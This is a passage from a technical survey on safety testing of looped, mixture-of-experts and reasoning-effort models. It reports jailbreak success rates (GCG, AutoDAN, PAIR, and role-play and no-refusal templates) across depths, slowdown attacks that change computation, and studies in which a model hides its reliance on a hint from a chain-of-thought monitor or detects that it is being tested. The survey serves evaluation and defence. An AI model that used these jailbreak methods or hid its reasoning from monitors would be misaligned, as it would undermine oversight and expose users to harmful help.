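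*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for two of its three models, but not for GPT-OSS. In GPT-OSS, a few experts seemed to specialise in harmful prompts when the count included only the top-ranked expert for each token, but most of this concentration disappeared when it included all the experts that ran. The most plausible reading is that some experts matter more to refusal than others, but that routing logs alone can't identify them.

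Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, found that safety-relevant neurons are 63% to 89% as dense in shared experts as in routed ones, depending on the model. A substantial part of the refusal mechanism may therefore run on every input. Evaluators should log shared and routed experts separately, since only the set of routed experts that run can differ between prompts.

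### Grouping test cases by route

Exact routes are useless as strata. Mixtral picks two of eight experts in each of 32 layers, which gives 28 possible pairs per layer and $28^{32}$ possible routes for a single token. An evaluator needs a summary, such as the share of a prompt's expert selections in layer $\ell$ that went to expert $e$:

$$a_{\ell,e}(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } x \text{ that layer } \ell \text{ sent to expert } e}{\text{number of expert selections for } x \text{ in layer } \ell}$$

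Prompts with similar values of $a$ can then form a group, but such groups mostly reflect subject matter. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared the routes of harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and structure, and found an average divergence of 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for randomly paired prompts. The route also differed less between refusing and complying with the same request than between different requests.

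Suppose a model gives harmful help with 20% of chemistry requests and 5% of fraud requests, whichever route they take. If the requests that take one route are 80% chemistry and 20% fraud, and those that take another are 20% chemistry and 80% fraud, the failure rates will be 17% and 8%. The first route will look about twice as dangerous, although the route has no effect.

The evaluator should therefore stratify prompts by topic first, with matched harmful and harmless prompts in each topic. Within a topic, the evaluator can compare failure rates between route groups and check whether real traffic uses routes that the test prompts never reach. A difference in failure rates within a topic is still only a correlation, because a prompt's wording affects both its route and the model's answer.

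For a model that always runs the same number of experts, testing which ones are skipped is a coverage check and a lower priority than testing each depth of a looped or layer-skipping model. It becomes more urgent if the server changes routes. Some serving methods redirect tokens to experts that other requests in the same batch already use, so the same prompt can take different routes at busy and quiet times. Comparing refusal rates under different loads then matters for routes as well as for depth.

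## Testing attacks at every depth

Most of the loop-count results so far come from plain harmful requests, but people who want harmful answers often rewrite a request until the model complies. With a variable-depth model, they may rewrite the request at one depth and use it at another, for example by developing a jailbreak on a downloaded copy that runs four loops and then sending it to a service that runs two. Wang and colleagues tested every such combination on Ouro and found that attacks work better at three or four loops than at one. Azizi and colleagues, however, found that attacks work better with fewer loops.

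### The source-by-inference-depth grid

The source depth is the number of loops the model runs while the attacker searches for a prompt that works. The inference depth is the number of loops it runs when it answers the finished prompt. Ouro runs one to four loops, so there are 16 combinations of source and inference depth.

Wang and colleagues used three automated attack methods. GCG uses the model's gradients to choose tokens to add to a request, so it needs access to the weights. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by mutation and selection. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request based on the target model's answers. The harmful requests came from the benchmarks AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct.

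Three methods, four benchmarks and four source depths give 48 sets of attack prompts for each model size. Running each set at four inference depths gives 192 conditions per checkpoint. The researchers built the sets once per model size and reused them on every safety-trained version. Reusing them saves a lot of computation but makes the test easier for the trained versions, because a real attacker could search for new prompts on the version they want to attack.

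### Summarising the grid

Suppose an attacker builds four versions of one harmful request, one at each source depth, and the model answers each version at every inference depth. The results here are invented:

| Prompt built at | Answer at 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loop | harmful | safe | harmful | safe |
| 2 loops | safe | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 3 loops | safe | safe | safe | harmful |
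| 4 loops | safe | safe | harmful | harmful |

Matched success covers the diagonal, where the attacker built the prompt at the depth that the model runs. It is 3 out of 4 here. Cross-depth success covers the other 12 cells and is 5 out of 12. If $A_{s,d}$ is the attack success rate for prompts built at depth $s$ and answered at depth $d$, then

$$\text{Matched} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d} A_{d,d}, \qquad \text{Cross} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{s \neq d} A_{s,d}$$

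Pooled-source success lets the attacker try all four versions at a given inference depth and counts a success if any of them works. With $J_n^{s \to d}$ equal to 1 when the answer to request $n$ is harmful, and $N$ requests, it is

$$P_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_s J_n^{s \to d}$$

Every column of the example contains a harmful answer, so pooled-source success is 100% at every depth.

Safety regression is the share of comparisons in which the same prompt gets a safe answer at one depth and a harmful answer at the next. Wang and colleagues compare two loops with three, and three with four. In the example, this gives eight comparisons, three of which go from safe to harmful. An average success rate can hide such reversals if other prompts change in the opposite direction.

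The success of real prompts can vary just as erratically with the number of loops. In one published case, a GCG prompt built at one loop succeeded on a safety-trained Ouro-2.6B at two and four loops but failed at one and three. In another, on a safety-trained Ouro-1.4B running three loops, a PAIR prompt built at three loops failed but a prompt built at two loops succeeded.

The next table gives the success rates on the two original Ouro models, averaged over benchmarks and depths:

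| Attack | 1.4B matched | 1.4B cross-depth | 1.4B pooled | 2.6B matched | 2.6B cross-depth | 2.6B pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 74.14% | 54.58% | 89.97% | 81.82% | 73.99% | 94.82% |
| AutoDAN | 49.60% | 43.77% | 74.10% | 51.62% | 51.49% | 81.26% |
| PAIR | 61.21% | 41.74% | 74.90% | 85.65% | 64.12% | 97.65% |

Attacks work better when the attacker knows the depth, but even with the wrong depth they succeed 42% to 74% of the time, so an operator can't rely on keeping the loop count secret. For PAIR, the advantage of matched prompts may be exaggerated, because the HarmBench classifier that scored the final answers also guided PAIR's search.

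The pooled rates are high partly because the attacker gets four tries. On Ouro-1.4B, a single GCG prompt succeeds 59% of the time on average. With four independent tries at that rate, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, more than the 90% observed. To learn whether using several source depths makes an attacker more dangerous, an evaluator would also need to pool four prompts built at the same depth.

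Wang and colleagues report safety regression only for versions of SafeBridge, their proposed repair, where it ranges from 1.83% to 7.17%. For the original Ouro-1.4B, the average attack success rates at each depth set a minimum for regression. Success rises by 12.85 points from two loops to three, so the response must have changed from safe to harmful for at least 12.85% of prompts. Success falls slightly from three loops to four, so the minimum for that step is zero. Averaged over both steps, regression is at least 6.4%, and it may be much higher.

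### Attack success by depth

Each attacked rate below is an average over all three methods, four benchmarks and four source depths. The plain rates are for the same requests without rewriting.

| Loops | Ouro-1.4B, plain | Ouro-1.4B, attacked | Ouro-2.6B, plain | Ouro-2.6B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.88% | 29.91% | 41.07% | 48.09% |
| 2 | 39.26% | 48.94% | 21.72% | 70.18% |
| 3 | 26.92% | 61.79% | 29.64% | 72.89% |
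| 4 | 24.44% | 61.10% | 28.32% | 71.47% |

On plain requests, Ouro-1.4B is slightly safer at four loops than at any other depth. Under attack, it gives harmful answers about twice as often at four loops as at one. The attacks raise the rate of harmful answers by 4 points at one loop and by 37 at four. A developer who tested only plain requests and chose four loops for safety would have picked one of the two worst depths against these attacks.

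On Ouro-2.6B, attack success peaks at three loops, but it is only 1.4 points lower at four, the last depth, and that difference hardly matters in practice. After DPO, a standard training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, attack success is 61.60% at three loops and 37.58% at four, so testing only the last depth would miss a serious weakness.

DPO has a different effect on Ouro-1.4B, where attack success is 2.72% at two loops and 35.44% at four. The low rate at two loops isn't enough to show that the model is safe, because at that depth it also refuses 63.20% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 1.60% at four loops. The two-loop model doesn't refuse everything, since it refuses only 9.17% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Attack tests, like tests with plain requests, need a harmless comparison set at every depth.

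### Templates combined with fewer loops

Azizi and colleagues used three fixed jailbreak templates, which anyone can wrap around a request without searching for a prompt that suits the model. One forbids refusal phrases, one asks for an agreeable opening, and one asks for an answer in the voice of an amoral character. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with each template. The table gives harmful compliance for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking after filtering out broken text:

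| Template | 2 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| No refusal phrases | 0.260 | 0.110 |
| Agreeable opening | 0.462 | 0.298 |
| Amoral character | 0.776 | 0.717 |

Halving the loop count changes compliance on plain requests by only one point, but raises it by 15 and 16 points with the first two templates. An operator who repeated only the plain safety test at two loops would conclude that the change was harmless. The six-point rise with the character template could easily be due to chance, because there were only about 100 answers at each depth.

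At one loop, the model helped with 44.7% of plain harmful requests. Adding the character template raised the rate to 83.0%, higher than with either the template or the low loop count alone.

Adding the template and running one loop instead of four each seem to shrink the share of requests that get no harmful help by a fixed factor. The increases in compliance can't add up, because their sum would exceed 100%. With four loops and no template, the share that gets no harmful help is 0.920. The template alone multiplies it by 0.31, and the change to one loop alone multiplies it by 0.60, so together they should leave about 0.17. This predicts a compliance rate of 0.83, which matches the result, although with so few prompts the match may be luck.

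The refusal gap falls too. For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking at four loops, it is 0.820 without a template and 0.263 with the character template. With the template at one loop, it is 0.052, meaning the model refuses harmful requests only slightly more often than harmless ones.

### Why the studies disagree about the worst depth

Differences between checkpoints can't fully explain why the studies' results differ. Azizi and colleagues ran most of their template tests on the Thinking models, while Wang and colleagues used the versions without extra reasoning training, but both teams also attacked the original Ouro-1.4B. On that model, the template against refusal phrases produced harmful help in 14.6% of answers at four loops and 35.4% at the worst depth. With the character template, the rates were 70.1% and 72.1%. Neither template shows the steep rise with depth that the automated attacks show. No one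 seems to have run automated attacks on the Thinking models at every depth.

The type of attack is probably a larger part of the explanation. On Ouro-1.4B, the weaker template works much better at a shallower depth, the stronger one works about equally well at four loops and at its worst depth, and the automated attacks work best at three or four loops. A strong attack may remove most refusals at every depth. The remaining difference between depths would then be how well the model can answer, which improves with more computation. To test this, an evaluator would divide the unsuccessful attacks into refusals and useless answers. If the explanation is right, the share of refusals should change little with depth, while useless answers should become rarer as depth increases.

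A test on another architecture gives partial support. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) ran GCG on two Llama models with added early exits. Success on the Llama 3 version rose with depth:

| Where the Llama 3 version stops | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Exit 15 | 4% | 2% |
| Exit 18 | 12% | 0% |
| Exit 21 | 12% | 12% |
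| Full depth | 28% | 28% |

With 50 requests per benchmark, the 95% interval for attack success on HarmBench is about 1% to 14% at the first exit and 17% to 42% at full depth, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the Llama 2 version, success rose only gently with depth. How much an attack method's success depends on depth can therefore differ between models.

In layer-skipping models too, Li and Harris found that safety doesn't improve steadily as more layers run. Looped models look riskier with less computation when the attacks use fixed templates, but with more computation when the prompts are optimised against the model. The two teams that tested looped models also used different judges and handled broken text differently. A proper comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same checkpoint, with the same judge and filter for broken text.

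**Averaging over source depths** may make a model look safer at one loop than it is. Three quarters of the prompts behind each attacked rate come from searches at other depths. Prompts may transfer well between two, three and four loops but less well to one loop, which is less similar to the rest. In Ouro-1.4B, for example, the refusal direction after one loop is still far from its final position. An attacker who knows that a service runs one loop would search at one loop, so evaluators should report the matched rate for each depth.

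Broken text could also hide harmful compliance when the model runs only one loop. Azizi and colleagues discard broken answers, but Wang and colleagues don't describe doing so. If broken answers count as safe, the measured rate of harmful compliance at one loop will be lower than the rate among coherent answers.

A rough correction divides each attacked rate by the share of coherent answers that Azizi and colleagues found on plain requests. It assumes that every answer judged harmful was coherent, so it makes the largest possible adjustment for a given coherent share. For Ouro-1.4B, the corrected rates are:

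| Loops | Attacked rate | Coherent share, plain requests | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9% | 58.5% | 51% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 88.1% | 56% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 92.3% | 67% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 92.3% | 66% |

The correction removes about half of the difference between one loop and four, but the order stays the same. The remaining difference is less certain at one loop, because attack prompts may produce more incoherent answers than plain prompts do. In template tests on this model and its trained versions, the lowest share of coherent answers that Azizi and colleagues found was 48%. If that share applied to the one-loop answers, the corrected rate would be 62%. For Ouro-2.6B, the same calculation with coherent shares from their equal-length runs gives 53% at one loop and 72% at two, so incoherent text probably doesn't explain the rise in that model. These corrected rates are estimates, and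 applying the filter to the saved answers would measure them directly.

No one has compared the judges on answers to attacks. Azizi and colleagues tried a second, larger judge, but it came from the same family and they used it only on plain requests. The choice of judge could have a large effect, as a printed answer from the DPO version of Ouro-2.6B shows. At four loops, the model drafts a summary of how it would answer a request about stealing health records, finds that the draft breaks its rules, and refuses. The HarmBench classifier counts this as a successful attack. The model learned to draft and then check in safety training, so such drafts can't explain the results for the original Ouro models, but they could inflate attack success at whichever depth produces the most of them. If users never see the drafts, evaluators should score the final reply separately.

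Hidden computation may also be easier to disrupt than written reasoning. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. An optimised five-token prefix cut the GSM8K accuracy of one such model, CODI, from 56.00% to 3.89%. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, the model CODI is based on, fell only from 40.67% to 25.33% when it reasoned in text. These results make it more plausible that extra loops could give an attacker more to exploit. They are weak evidence for the conflict over depth, though, because the paper measured wrong maths answers, not harmful help, and didn't vary the number of loops.

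### Inputs that change the depth

So far, the evaluator has set the inference depth. If the model sets it, an input might also change how much computation the model runs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces research on this to ILFO, an attack that used small input changes to undo up to 100% of adaptive networks' computational savings. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) attacked image classifiers that stop early when they are confident. Their attack, DeepSloth, made small changes to images that kept the classifiers uncertain at each early exit. It reduced the classifiers' efficacy by 90% to 100%. Efficacy is close to 1 when most inputs stop very early and 0 when none do.

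Attacks meant only to cause wrong answers had less predictable effects on depth. One cut a ResNet-56 classifier's accuracy from 87% to 1% but raised its efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, meaning it stopped earlier. Another lowered a VGG-16 classifier's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.55, so it stopped later. A jailbreak could also increase or decrease a language model's depth without the attacker intending it.

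Changes to text can also prevent early exits. In *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) tested three early-exit methods on small language models that classify sentences. In one example, replacing "He" with "Her" made a model pass all 11 early exits and give the wrong answer. On one task, their slowdown attack cut efficacy from 0.28 to 0.05. An ordinary attack meant to cause wrong answers often had little effect on efficacy, but on one method it cut it from 0.50 to 0.19.

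Gu and colleagues survey later attacks of this kind. One slowed early-exit language models by up to five times. Another stopped a model from skipping unimportant tokens, which doubled or tripled its computation. Responses can also slow down without any increase in depth. On Mixtral-8x7B, repetitive prompts sent all tokens to the same few experts and made responses take about three times as long, because some processors were overloaded while others waited. An outsider who inferred depth from response time would wrongly conclude that depth had increased.

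These slowdown studies measure computation, delay and sometimes accuracy, but not whether a change in depth makes a language model more likely to help with harmful requests. Gu and colleagues also describe RouteHijack, a jailbreak that manipulates expert routing and can increase computation. It comes closest to combining slowdown with harmful compliance, but it does not target the number of loops.

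An attacker could in principle manipulate Ouro's gate to change how many loops the model runs. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) explains that the gate computes the probability of stopping after each loop as a linear function of the internal state. With stopping probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, as in the earlier example, and a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after three loops. A change in wording that raised the second value to 0.5 would make it stop after two. An attacker might want more or fewer loops, depending on the prompt. The input can't change the loop count if the operator fixes it.

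Evaluators can use their existing prompts to check whether an attack changes the model's depth. They can run each harmful request with and without the attack, keeping the gate switched on, and compare the depth logs. Adding the attack template to harmless requests shows whether the template alone causes any change. Azizi and colleagues found almost no difference in depth between harmful and harmless prompts, but their comparison doesn't show how jailbreaks affect the gate.

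The grid also gives a cautious estimate of what an attacker could gain by controlling the depth. For each attack prompt, count a success if the answer is harmful at any of the four depths:

$$B_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_d J_n^{s \to d}$$

In the invented example, the attack succeeds with three of the four prompts at four loops, but with all four if the attacker can choose the depth. If the success rate with a chosen depth is close to the rate at the deployed depth, controlling the depth helps the attacker little. The estimate of the chosen-depth rate is exact only when the model uses one depth for the whole answer. A gate that changes depth from token to token could produce a harmful answer that doesn't appear at any fixed depth, so the gated system needs its own attack test.

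## Reasoning effort and computation that leaves no text

Few services let a user change how many loops or layers a model runs. Most widely used models instead vary how much reasoning text they generate before answering. The user may choose a reasoning effort, the model may set the amount itself, or a router may send each request to a quicker or more thorough model. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels for that model, from low to max.

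Writing more tokens gives a model more sequential computation, because each token requires another pass through the network, and that pass can use everything the model has written so far. Refusal rates can change with the amount of writing but, as with loops, studies disagree about whether they rise or fall.

### The setting and the tokens actually used

An effort level doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, had models prepare for a job interview by picking 25 questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 are unlawful under US employment law. They ran three of the models at low and high effort. With a company policy memo pressing for unlawful questions, the average amount of reasoning was:

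| Model | Unit | Low effort | High effort | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | tokens | 2,058 | 4,295 | 109% |
| Qwen3 235B | tokens | 4,452 | 4,933 | 11% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | characters | 908 | 2,954 | 225% |

The two settings were almost the same for Qwen3, so if its behaviour doesn't change between them, we can infer very little about the effect of reasoning.

Sonnet's two settings limited its reasoning to 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. At high effort it wrote 2,954 characters, or roughly 740 tokens. That is less than a tenth of the limit, so the limit can rarely have cut the reasoning short, assuming the service returned all of it. Raising a limit directly affects only the prompts on which the model would have reached the lower one. But Sonnet wrote three times as much under the higher limit, so the setting also seems to influence reasoning that stays well below the limit.

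Evaluators should log the requested setting, any token limit and whether the model reached it, the number of reasoning tokens used and, if there is a router, which model answered. Some services don't report reasoning tokens, so the table gives Sonnet's reasoning length in characters. To measure the effect of effort, evaluators should compare settings on the same prompts. Harder prompts tend to lead to more reasoning, so comparing long answers with short ones would mix the effect of effort with that of prompt difficulty, as comparing depths the model chose does.

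### Conflicting results on effort and refusal

More reasoning can help a model refuse when no part of the prompt states the harmful aim. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, took 100 requests from AdvBench and used a language model to split each one into two, three or four fragments, none of which contains the whole request. They put the fragments in a prompt, either alone or scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of text from books, and ended with a neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. The share of safe answers rose with effort:

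| Model | Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | none | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

Fu and colleagues also report average safety rates across context lengths of 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4% for low, medium and high effort. The low-effort figure can't be a plain average of GPT-OSS-120B's rates at the three lengths, because two of those rates are 72% and 12%, and the average would be at least 28% even if every answer at the third length was unsafe. It is clear that safety rises with effort, but the rates for each length are safer to quote than the averages.

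In the main comparison of 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B averages 40% safe answers at 64,000 tokens, the same as at medium effort. At low effort the rate is 12%, so treating 40% as the model's score would greatly understate the risk there.

GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning text suggests that higher effort helped the model recognise when the combined fragments were harmful. At low effort, the text averaged 311 characters, and in 72.7% of cases the model combined the fragments without recognising that the result was harmful. At high effort, the text averaged 3,884 characters, and this happened in 13.0% of cases.

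Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, which used 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They shortened each model's reasoning by cutting it off at a fraction of its natural length and making the model answer, and lengthened it by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning. With more reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

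The models seem to settle most of these decisions early. Ri and colleagues compared each model with reasoning on and off, sampling 32 answers per prompt each way. Depending on the model and the prompt set, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. A linear probe on the internal state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The researchers also sampled eight answers from each partial reasoning text and computed

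$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of refusals. $V$ is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, which is about what a 95-to-5 split would give.

In HireWatch, the effect depends on the model and the pressure in the prompt. The next table gives the average percentage of the model's chosen questions that were unlawful, over 100 trials per cell. The manager's memo is a request for the model to look into the candidate's home situation and health, and the policy memo lists areas as mandatory.

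| Model | Memo | Reasoning off | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | manager | 51.1 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| | policy | 63.4 | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | manager | 8.4 | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| | policy | 20.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | manager | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| | policy | 14.5 | 17.3 | 22.8 |

Without a memo, the rate of unlawful picks never exceeded 2.1% at any setting. Under the policy memo, Gemini and Qwen3 picked more unlawful questions at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. For Gemini, "no reasoning" was a request for minimal reasoning, and Nghiem and colleagues couldn't verify that none took place. Gemini's improvement under the manager's memo is less certain, because the median change across paired trials was zero.

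Sonnet's rise under the policy memo may not be real. Nghiem and colleagues had to raise its sampling temperature from 0 to 1 when they switched reasoning on. The scoring may also be at fault. In the main study, nearly all of Sonnet's unlawful picks came from malformed answers, which are those that don't list exactly 25 questions. Excluding them lowers its average rate from 2.47% to 0.10%. Under the policy memo, malformed answers rose from 22% with reasoning off to 30% with it on. Some may be partial refusals that list unlawful questions in order to reject them, which a script that extracts question numbers would count as selections. Checking this would require reading the answers.

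### What separates these cases

Fu and colleagues' results conflict less with Ri and colleagues' than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Fu and colleagues varied effort only on GPT-OSS models. GPT-OSS-20B, the only model in both sets of experiments, refused harmful requests more often in both when it reasoned more. In Ri and colleagues' tests, it also refused harmless requests more often. Fu and colleagues' effort results cover only harmful aims, so part of the improvement they found could be a general shift towards refusal.

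The task probably matters as well. A model given a fragmented request has nothing to refuse until it has put the pieces together, so reasoning can help. Ri and colleagues' prompts contain the whole request, even if some disguise it, and the model's internal state largely predicts the outcome before it writes anything. In HireWatch, the memo is itself an instruction, and a model that reasons for longer may follow it more thoroughly.

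The studies also changed the amount of reasoning in different ways. Cutting the reasoning text short makes the model answer from an unfinished argument. GPT-OSS receives its effort level as a line in the prompt, so a low setting can change the model's approach from the first token. Cutting the text and lowering the setting may therefore not be interchangeable, unlike truncation and gated exit in Ouro, so an evaluator should test the setting that users have.

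Fu and colleagues' materials would make a good test of these explanations. They include the same harmful requests in open and fragmented form, with harmless counterparts for both. An evaluator could run all four sets at every effort level on at least two model families, with and without a memo that demands compliance. If extra reasoning mainly helps a model detect hidden harm, refusals should rise with effort for the fragmented harmful requests and stay low for the harmless ones.

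### Capability tests and conduct tests

A dangerous-capability test measures the most that a model can do, for example in hacking or biology. A low score at a weak setting is therefore little comfort. A refusal or conduct test measures how the model behaves towards the people who use it, so it has to cover every setting in use. If $C_e$ is the capability score at effort $e$ and $H_e$ is the rate of harmful help, the results that matter are

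$$\max_e C_e \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_{\text{low}},\, H_{\text{medium}},\, \ldots,\, H_{\text{max}}$$

Reasoning effort can greatly change a capability score. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model scored roughly 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max effort on FrontierCode Diamond, a difficult coding test. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% to 6% at every effort level.

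A model doesn't always perform best at its highest effort setting. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, at high effort rather than max. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that too much effort may have lowered that model's results in biology tests. Anthropic attributed some of the failures in those tests to unproductive self-checking and over-engineering. A skilled user would presumably have tried another setting, so a capability test should include at least the top two or three effort levels and report the best result.

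Conduct tests run only with reasoning off and at high effort can miss the worst results. Under the policy memo, Gemini's rate of picking unlawful questions was highest at low effort, at 80%, compared with 63% with reasoning off and 71% at high effort.

A result about a model's conduct at one effort level is hard to generalise to others. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found signs in 41.1% of high-effort samples that GPT-6 Astra had detected it was being tested. The rate could be quite different at low effort, and a lower rate might only mean that the model wrote less about being tested. OpenAI made a similar extrapolation in its system card for GPT-5. It did not rerun its safety tests on the pro version, which uses extra computation in parallel, because it considered the results from the ordinary reasoning version strong proxies. OpenAI may have been right,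 but it could have checked by running a few hundred prompts on the pro version.

Running the 460 prompts from the loop-count sweep at five effort levels produces 2,300 answers. If the operator can also choose among four loop counts, testing every combination takes 20 runs and produces 9,200 answers. A smaller plan varies effort at the deployed loop count, then varies loop count at the deployed effort, then tests the worst effort level with the worst loop count. This takes at most nine runs but could miss an unexpected interaction between the two settings.

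### Loops as reasoning that leaves no text

Loops and written reasoning both add sequential computation, but an overseer can read only the written reasoning. Running Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with eight loops instead of four increases the number of layer steps between readable tokens from 96 to 192.

Token count is also a poor guide to how much a looped model computes. Inkling 2 Mini runs 12 of its 24 layers three times, so each token takes 48 layer steps. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares it with Qwen3.8 27B, which gets the same score on the site's intelligence index. Inkling 2 Mini generated about 38% more tokens but used about 2.8 times less compute, mostly because far fewer of its parameters are active.

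One way to measure unwritten reasoning is to make the model answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses such results to estimate a model's time horizon, the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time without writing anything first ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning). The researchers measure a question's difficulty by estimating how long a person would need to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Their second measure is the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older model, used in any successful attempt out of eight.

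Thinking Machines Lab reports a horizon of this kind for its research model with a variable number of loops. The horizon rose from 16 seconds with one loop to 37 seconds with three. A task that takes a person 37 seconds is still short, so this model would probably have to write out any complicated plan. Extra loops didn't improve its scores on tests of factual knowledge, but its score on a benchmark of serial reasoning kept improving up to ten loops, so its horizon may also keep rising past three. Evaluators should measure the horizon at the highest loop count an operator could select, since a capability test at the usual count could underestimate the model.

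### Whether the text still reveals what the model is doing

Thinking Machines Lab also found that with more loops, the model's written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible, and its scores on sabotage tests did not trend upward. Legible reasoning can still omit what led to the answer.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested for such omissions. In five of their eight tasks, the model gets a question along with the correct answer, which the prompt presents as the user's guess. A second language model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and flags it if it says that the model relied on the guess. If $p_1$ is the share of correct answers with the guess and $p_0$ the share without it, at least a fraction

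$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers must depend on the guess. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by $R$ and capped at 1.

If a model is right 80% of the time with the guess and 20% without it, $R$ is 0.75. If the monitor flags 45% of the correct answers, the score is 0.60. The score doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 1. An evaluator should also count how often the monitor flags reasoning that didn't use the guess.

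Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang ran the two Ouro Thinking models at four, six and eight loops, with every token going through every loop. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model not to mention what had determined its answer. The monitorability of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking then fell clearly on three tasks:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
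| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Average accuracy over the eight tasks was 66.7% at four loops and 67.2% at eight, so lost ability doesn't explain the drop. Shorter text doesn't explain it either, since the average response grew from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens. In one logic puzzle, the model's text at four loops included a statement that the user's guess was correct, followed by deliberation about how to reach that answer without relying on the guess. At eight loops, the model gave the same solution without mentioning the guess.

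Since the prompt asked for concealment, the model may simply have followed that instruction better with more loops. This is weaker evidence than spontaneous concealment would be, but it still matters for oversight because a monitor that works at four loops could fail at eight if a user or training gives the model a reason to hide something.

Six and eight loops both exceed Ouro's trained depth. The researchers left out the two-loop setting because the model repeated itself too often on the harder tasks, so they have no results for the lower-computation settings an operator might choose. The size of the drop is uncertain because the logic task has only 50 questions and the comparison includes only those where the guess helped at all three loop counts.

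Looping by itself didn't seem to make models harder to monitor. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 78.8% over the eight tasks under the same instruction to conceal. Six ordinary models of similar size or depth scored between 66.2% and 79.3%, though differences in training could hide a modest effect. The result fits the argument in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that total depth matters more than whether the layers repeat. By that argument, 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 run once. A larger concern in the essay is that an operator can easily raise the loop count later.

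Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang discuss two possible causes: Astra's suspected looped architecture, and greater ability, which lets a model solve more without writing out its reasoning. Outsiders can't separate the two without a version of Astra that runs at several depths. But Forkast adds that monitoring Astra's actions alone works better than it did for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

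A developer's depth figure can't replace these tests. Redwood Research notes that its measure of opaque serial depth ignores some training choices that make written reasoning more or less interpretable. Two models with the same figure can therefore differ in how much an evaluator can learn from their text. When the text reveals too little, the evaluator can ask follow-up questions. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved monitoring by asking such questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the models' replies. With a looped model, the evaluator should run the follow-up at the same loop count as the original answer, because the model may reveal more at one count than at another.

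## How many test prompts each depth needs

Suppose the model runs only one loop (depth 1) on 2% of harmful prompts. A benchmark of 500 harmful prompts then has only ten at that depth. If the model helps with 5% of harmful requests there, the evaluator has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of seeing no failures.

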